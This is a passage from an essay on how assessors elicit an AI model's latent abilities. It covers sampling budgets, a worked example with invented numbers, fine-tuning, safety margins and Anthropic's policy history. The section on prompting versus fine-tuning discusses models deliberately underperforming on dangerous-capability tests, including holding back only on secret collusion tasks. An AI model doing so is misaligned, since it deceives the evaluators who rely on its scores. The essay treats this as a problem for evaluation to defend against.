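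3. Sample the whole task. If every attempt fails, report the highest success rate that the failures do not rule out.
4. Test each part of the task from a correct starting point, and test separately whether the model can chain easy steps.
5. Fine-tune a copy lightly and record how fast performance rises, including on material that the training examples leave out.
6. Test with the tools the actor can already get, and supply by hand the likely output of tools the actor may get soon.
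7. Set a safety margin for whatever these tests cannot measure, above all a new base model.
8. List the events that would make the result out of date.

Assessors have to set the search budget before they start testing. Otherwise, they can stop as soon as the score looks reassuring, or carry on until they find something alarming.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a small software firm wants a model to move a library's catalogue program from one database system to another. (The firm, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented.) The firm can run up to 20 attempts at each job, check the results with an automatic test suite, and pay the model's provider to fine-tune a copy on up to 200 examples. It will stop assigning an engineer to these jobs once the model gets 90% of them right on the first attempt.

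The assessor tries ten prompts on easier versions of the job, since all ten might score zero on the full version, and keeps the best one. The tests then give these results:

| Test | Invented result | What the assessor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job, 300 attempts | No successes | With this prompt and no manual, the success rate is below 1% (at 95% confidence) |
| Each of six stages, 50 attempts, with the earlier stages done correctly | 96%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 96% on five stages; 4% on rewriting the queries | One stage causes most of the trouble |
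| Six easy edits in a row, 50 attempts | 94% | The model can chain short, easy steps |
| Rewriting the queries after fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 200 examples | 6%, 14% and 40%; still 4% on commands that the examples left out | The training taught particular commands |
| Rewriting the queries with the database manual in the prompt | 82% | The model lacked facts about the new database but can use them |
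| Whole job with the manual, 100 attempts | 31% | The ability is latent for anyone who has the manual |
| Rewriting the queries with hand-made output from a translation tool that a company has announced | 98% | The tool should help only a little more than the manual does |

The 300 failures are weak evidence by themselves. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 1%, which would give a firm with 20 attempts an 18% chance of at least one success. The assessor would need about 1,170 failures in a row to lower the upper estimate of that chance to 5%.

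The six stage rates multiply to an expected success rate of 2.7% for the whole job. At that rate, the probability of 300 straight failures is only about 1 in 3,500, so the assessor might suspect that the model cannot chain the stages. But the 4% rate comes from just two successes in 50 attempts, and the true rate for that stage could be as low as 0.5%, which would raise the probability of 300 failures to about 36%. The model makes each easy edit correctly 99% of the time, so it should finish 94% of the chains of easy edits. It does, which suggests that it can chain stages. Had it finished only 30%, the assessor would have looked for a fault in planning or memory before blaming the queries.

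The fine-tuning result suggests that the model did not know the query language, because it improved gradually and only on commands in the examples. If ten examples had raised success to 80% on every command, including those not in the examples, the assessor would have concluded that the model already knew the language and had not been using it. By also recording the loss on each training example, the assessor could calculate excess description length and compare it with the figure for the old database's language, which the model is known to have mastered.

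With the manual, the stage rates predict 55% success on the whole job, but the model achieves 31%. That gap is too large to be chance, so long runs must still involve some problem that the easy edits did not reveal. An early decision might pass the check at its own stage and cause trouble two stages later. The assessor can report the gap without knowing the cause. The gap hardly matters to the firm, because at 31% per attempt, 20 attempts checked with a test suite will produce a working result 99.9% of the time.

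The announced translation tool would raise success on the queries from 82% to 98%. If it changes nothing else, success on the whole job should rise from 31% to about 37%.

A report that said only "the model cannot migrate databases" would have been wrong, although the 300 failures were real. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what every evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. In her biology example, a model's ability to spot errors that testers have added to published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone work out why an experiment failed. Similarly, success with one catalogue and one well-written manual would not show that the model could migrate a bank's records.

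### Larger budgets in a 2026 benchmark

The worked example used one budget for sampling, but scores can keep rising long after an assessor would normally stop. In October 2026, Induction Labs published FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 long tasks in six areas. Each agent gets 12 hours on a computer and an allowance of $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing power and data. The scores for two models appear in EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models as Tests Expose*:

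| Allowance | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45.4 | 25.5 |
| $50 | 52.4 | not given |
| $200 | 58.8 | 29.6 |

Opus gained about 3 points each time its allowance doubled, and the gains had not begun to shrink at $200, so the highest score in its column is not the most it could score. Kimi gained about 1 point per doubling, and with $200 it still scored far below Opus with $10.

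In 28% of runs, agents used the allowance not just for extra attempts but to add newly trained components to existing models or train a model from scratch. Because a larger budget can give agents a different route to success, assessors should report what an agent used its budget for as well as how much it used. They should also test at several budgets, because the effect of a larger budget depends on the task, as McFadyen and colleagues found when they raised the token limits.

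### Whether prompting or fine-tuning can put a ceiling on risk

In the invented example, the model was trying to do the job. Assessors of dangerous abilities cannot assume this, and they usually want to find a ceiling, which is a level of ability that the model will not exceed once people are using it. They can look for it by prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing, or by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself.

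Prompting takes less work, because the same helpful-only model can be used for many tasks. But treating the prompted score as an upper limit on what the model can do in use requires three assumptions. The first is that the assessor has thought of every reason the model might do worse in the test than in use, such as deliberate underperformance, a trained aversion to harmful work, or a habit of doing what a person would do even where the model could do better. The second is that helpful-only training has removed most of these causes, and the third is that any that remain are unlikely.

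The plausibility of the second assumption depends on how many tasks the behaviour affects. If the developer includes some harmful-looking tasks in helpful-only training, a general aversion to harm will show up and training can remove it. But a model that holds back on only the few tasks that matter most may never show the behaviour during training.

The assessor then has to argue separately that the model is not holding back. It would help to show that the model cannot devise a strategy for holding back even when asked, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that they fall in the usual way as questions get harder. The trend across earlier models is poor evidence for abilities that tend to appear suddenly, because a model that is not holding back may also depart from it.

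Fine-tuning on the task attacks deliberate underperformance directly, but it has assumptions of its own:

- A model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks. Suppose an assessor has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in each set. If the model holds back only when asked to collude secretly with another AI system, and that task is in the test set, training never touches the problem.
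- Training penalises underperformance. When the examples are human demonstrations, training rewards the model for matching people, who may not be using the best method for a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Training an agent to copy people could make it worse.
- Penalising the behaviour removes it. A few expensive demonstrations may be too few, and if the model holds back only rarely, doing so barely affects the training loss.

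Reinforcement learning avoids the problem with human demonstrations because it rewards whatever works. But it can't reinforce a promising approach that the model never tries. An assessor can partly address this by telling the model which approach to try and checking that it carries out the approach competently.

The experiments with password-locked models partly support the third assumption, because a little fine-tuning often restored the hidden ability. But researchers had to build those models from abilities they could already observe, and they cannot build a test case for an ability that no model has yet displayed.

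Task-specific fine-tuning is the stronger of the two methods when the assessor has enough examples and reason to suspect deliberate underperformance. However, it may also teach the model something new. This is a problem if the assessor wants to know whether an ability is latent. It matters much less if the assessor wants an upper limit on what the model can do, because it makes the result too high rather than too low. The assessor can serve both purposes by reporting the scores before and after fine-tuning, along with the amount of training.

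### Margins and reasons to test again

A ceiling found in this way holds only for the conditions the assessor considered. A safety margin allows for changes that nobody can test yet. It is the gap between the score at which people start taking precautions and the score that would be dangerous.

The invented firm's critical level was 90% success on the first attempt. Suppose the last three versions of the model, tested the same way, scored 5%, 14% and 31%. A convenient way to extend the series is to convert each success rate p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the forecast from passing 100%. The log-odds have risen by about 1.07 per version. If that continues, the next three versions will score 57%, 79% and 92%. With a margin of one version, the warning line is 75%, since a model at that level could have a successor at 90%. With a margin of two versions, it is 51%.

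A forecast based on only two increases is unreliable, because one lucky or unlucky training run could distort it. The calculation is also impossible if every version scores zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The assessor would then have to extrapolate from scores on the separate stages, or on versions of the task with hints.

Some changes come without warning from the model's developer. An assessor can list them beforehand, with the tests that each one calls for:

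| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or document becomes available | It may supply a part of the task that the model lacked | Repeat the stages it affects, then the whole task |
| Someone publishes a better prompt or scaffold | The old sampling used a weaker one | Sample the whole task again |
| Someone publishes a better training method or dataset | The same training budget now goes further | Repeat the fine-tuning |
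| Running the model becomes cheaper | The actor can afford more attempts | Recalculate the actor's chance of success, and sample more if necessary |
| The weights leak, or the developer releases them | More people can fine-tune the model | Reconsider which routes are open |
| The developer trains a new base model | The old weights are no longer the ones in use | Repeat everything |

A fall in price can overturn a conclusion without any new experiment. If the cost of an attempt drops by 90%, the invented firm can make 200 attempts instead of 20. If the success rate is 1%, which 300 failures did not quite exclude, the firm's chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 87%.

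Tests go out of date too. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, that its agents beat every public benchmark of hacking skill within four weeks. Once models score close to the maximum on a test, repeating it on the next model won't show how much that model has improved.

### How Anthropic's rules have changed

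Anthropic published the first company framework for assessing catastrophic risks from its own models in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks also became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, shows what became of some of the early numerical rules:

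| | 2023 policy | October 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | 1% of compute | Match the expected efforts of potential adversaries | "Significant effort", with no set amount |
| Safety margin | A sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add | No numerical margin |
| Repeat testing | Every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra analyses of some models |

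The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a chapter on capability assessment, with a preliminary and a comprehensive stage. The current version has no such chapter and does not require fine-tuning. Anthropic writes in the current policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic had good reason to drop the sixfold buffer, having concluded in 2024 that evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Forecasting research since then is more encouraging but uneven, and van Adrichem and colleagues' long-range forecasts relied on worked solutions that would not exist for many dangerous tasks.

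The 1% rule had a different weakness. It set a quota of computing power but did not ensure that testers used it well. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page about the policy's history that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques while the rule was in force. Testers had not always sampled several answers and kept the best, or let the model reason in writing before it answered. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it had begun to track such gaps. A published list of the methods tried would have let outsiders notice the omissions.

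The 2024 rule, to match the efforts of adversaries, was closer to the first two steps of the procedure above. AISI's elicitation protocol also begins with attackers of differing skill and resources. The current policy still describes potential adversaries, such as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, but it does not tie the amount of elicitation to what they could do.

Its rules on repeat testing focus on new models. Besides the regular reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new public tool or a fall in prices would not by itself require an extra analysis, so either might not be covered until the next regular report, up to six months later.

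Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models. For AI research, Anthropic's policy addresses this problem by counting forecasts. A model line meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and if automated research could plausibly explain much of that doubling.

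Anthropic used that provision in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold based on expected future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the filing concerned future models, which assessors could not test, rather than Claude Mythos 5.2, which they could.

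METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the alternative is to wait for a model that will already be dangerous when it arrives, but a forecast depends more on judgment than a test does.

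### Cost and false alarms

The full procedure is expensive. If one attempt at the invented database job cost $40, the 300 attempts would cost $12,000, and the 1,170 needed for a stronger bound would cost $46,800. Few organisations could afford this for every task and every new model.

Much of the saving can come from testing individual stages before making whole attempts. If each stage test costs $5, all 300 cost $1,500, and they would have located the problem that $12,000 of whole attempts did not. An assessor can also stop sampling after one well-checked success when the only question is whether the ability is latent. Continuing to sample through a long run of failures is worth the money only when a success would do serious harm.

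Frequent testing can leave too little time to do each test well. In 2024, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and found that the delay had improved the elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. An assessor with a limited budget might do better to run short, cheap tests often, and to run the full procedure only when those tests or one of the listed events gives a reason to.

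Another objection is that, with enough prompts, tools and training, an assessor will get almost any model to succeed at almost any task, and will raise the alarm every time. Some of these alarms will be errors. If an assessor runs 20 tests and each has a 1% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 18%. The assessor can reduce this to about 0.2% by requiring each success to recur on a fresh version of the task, provided that the errors are independent.

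Some alarms will be accurate but unimportant, and the stated budget helps to identify them. A finding that the model succeeds after fine-tuning on 200 expert examples is no cause for concern if the actor has no expert and no way to fine-tune. The assessor should also ask what the actor could do without the model. If the missing ingredient is a public manual that any competent person could follow, the model may save that person a week of work without making anything new possible. Even with these checks, a wider search will catch more latent abilities but also delay more harmless models, and the acceptable delay depends on the harm in question.

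### When outsiders cannot see what they are testing

Outside assessors often cannot carry out the procedure because they have no access to the weights and may not know whether other systems are altering the model's outputs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that users could not see. These reduced the model's performance for people developing advanced language models, including work on training pipelines and chip designs, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

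If an outside assessor had asked Fable 5 to improve a training pipeline and it had failed 200 times, the model might have lacked the ability, or it might have had the ability while a hidden safeguard weakened its answers. More attempts would not have distinguished these cases, because every attempt would have gone through the same safeguard. The usual calculation would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate, but only for the product as Anthropic was then serving it.

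Visible refusals do much less damage to a test than a safeguard that quietly makes answers worse, because the assessor knows which failures to discard. If the model had openly declined 150 of the 200 requests, the assessor could have set those aside and calculated the bound from the other 50 failures. The bound would have been 5.8%, which is weaker but still valid.

Critics, including the research firm SemiAnalysis, called the policy "secret sabotage". *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) also reports that Anthropic apologised two days after the release and said it would change course. A developer may have good reasons to restrict some kinds of help. It can do so without spoiling outside tests if it marks every answer a safeguard has altered, or gives vetted assessors a version without the safeguard.

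Several leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but access alone does not make the results useful, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment on points where another expert might disagree.

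Anthropic's policy requires outside review in two cases. One is when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not assess its conclusions. The other is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for a public or private review. The reviewers then see nearly everything but may not publish confidential details. Even under such restrictions, a developer could disclose much about how it tested a model without revealing how it built it. It could publish the number of attempts, the prompting methods, the amount of fine-tuning, the tools and the upper bound on the success rate. These details would help competitors little and would let outsiders judge whether a reported failure followed a serious search.
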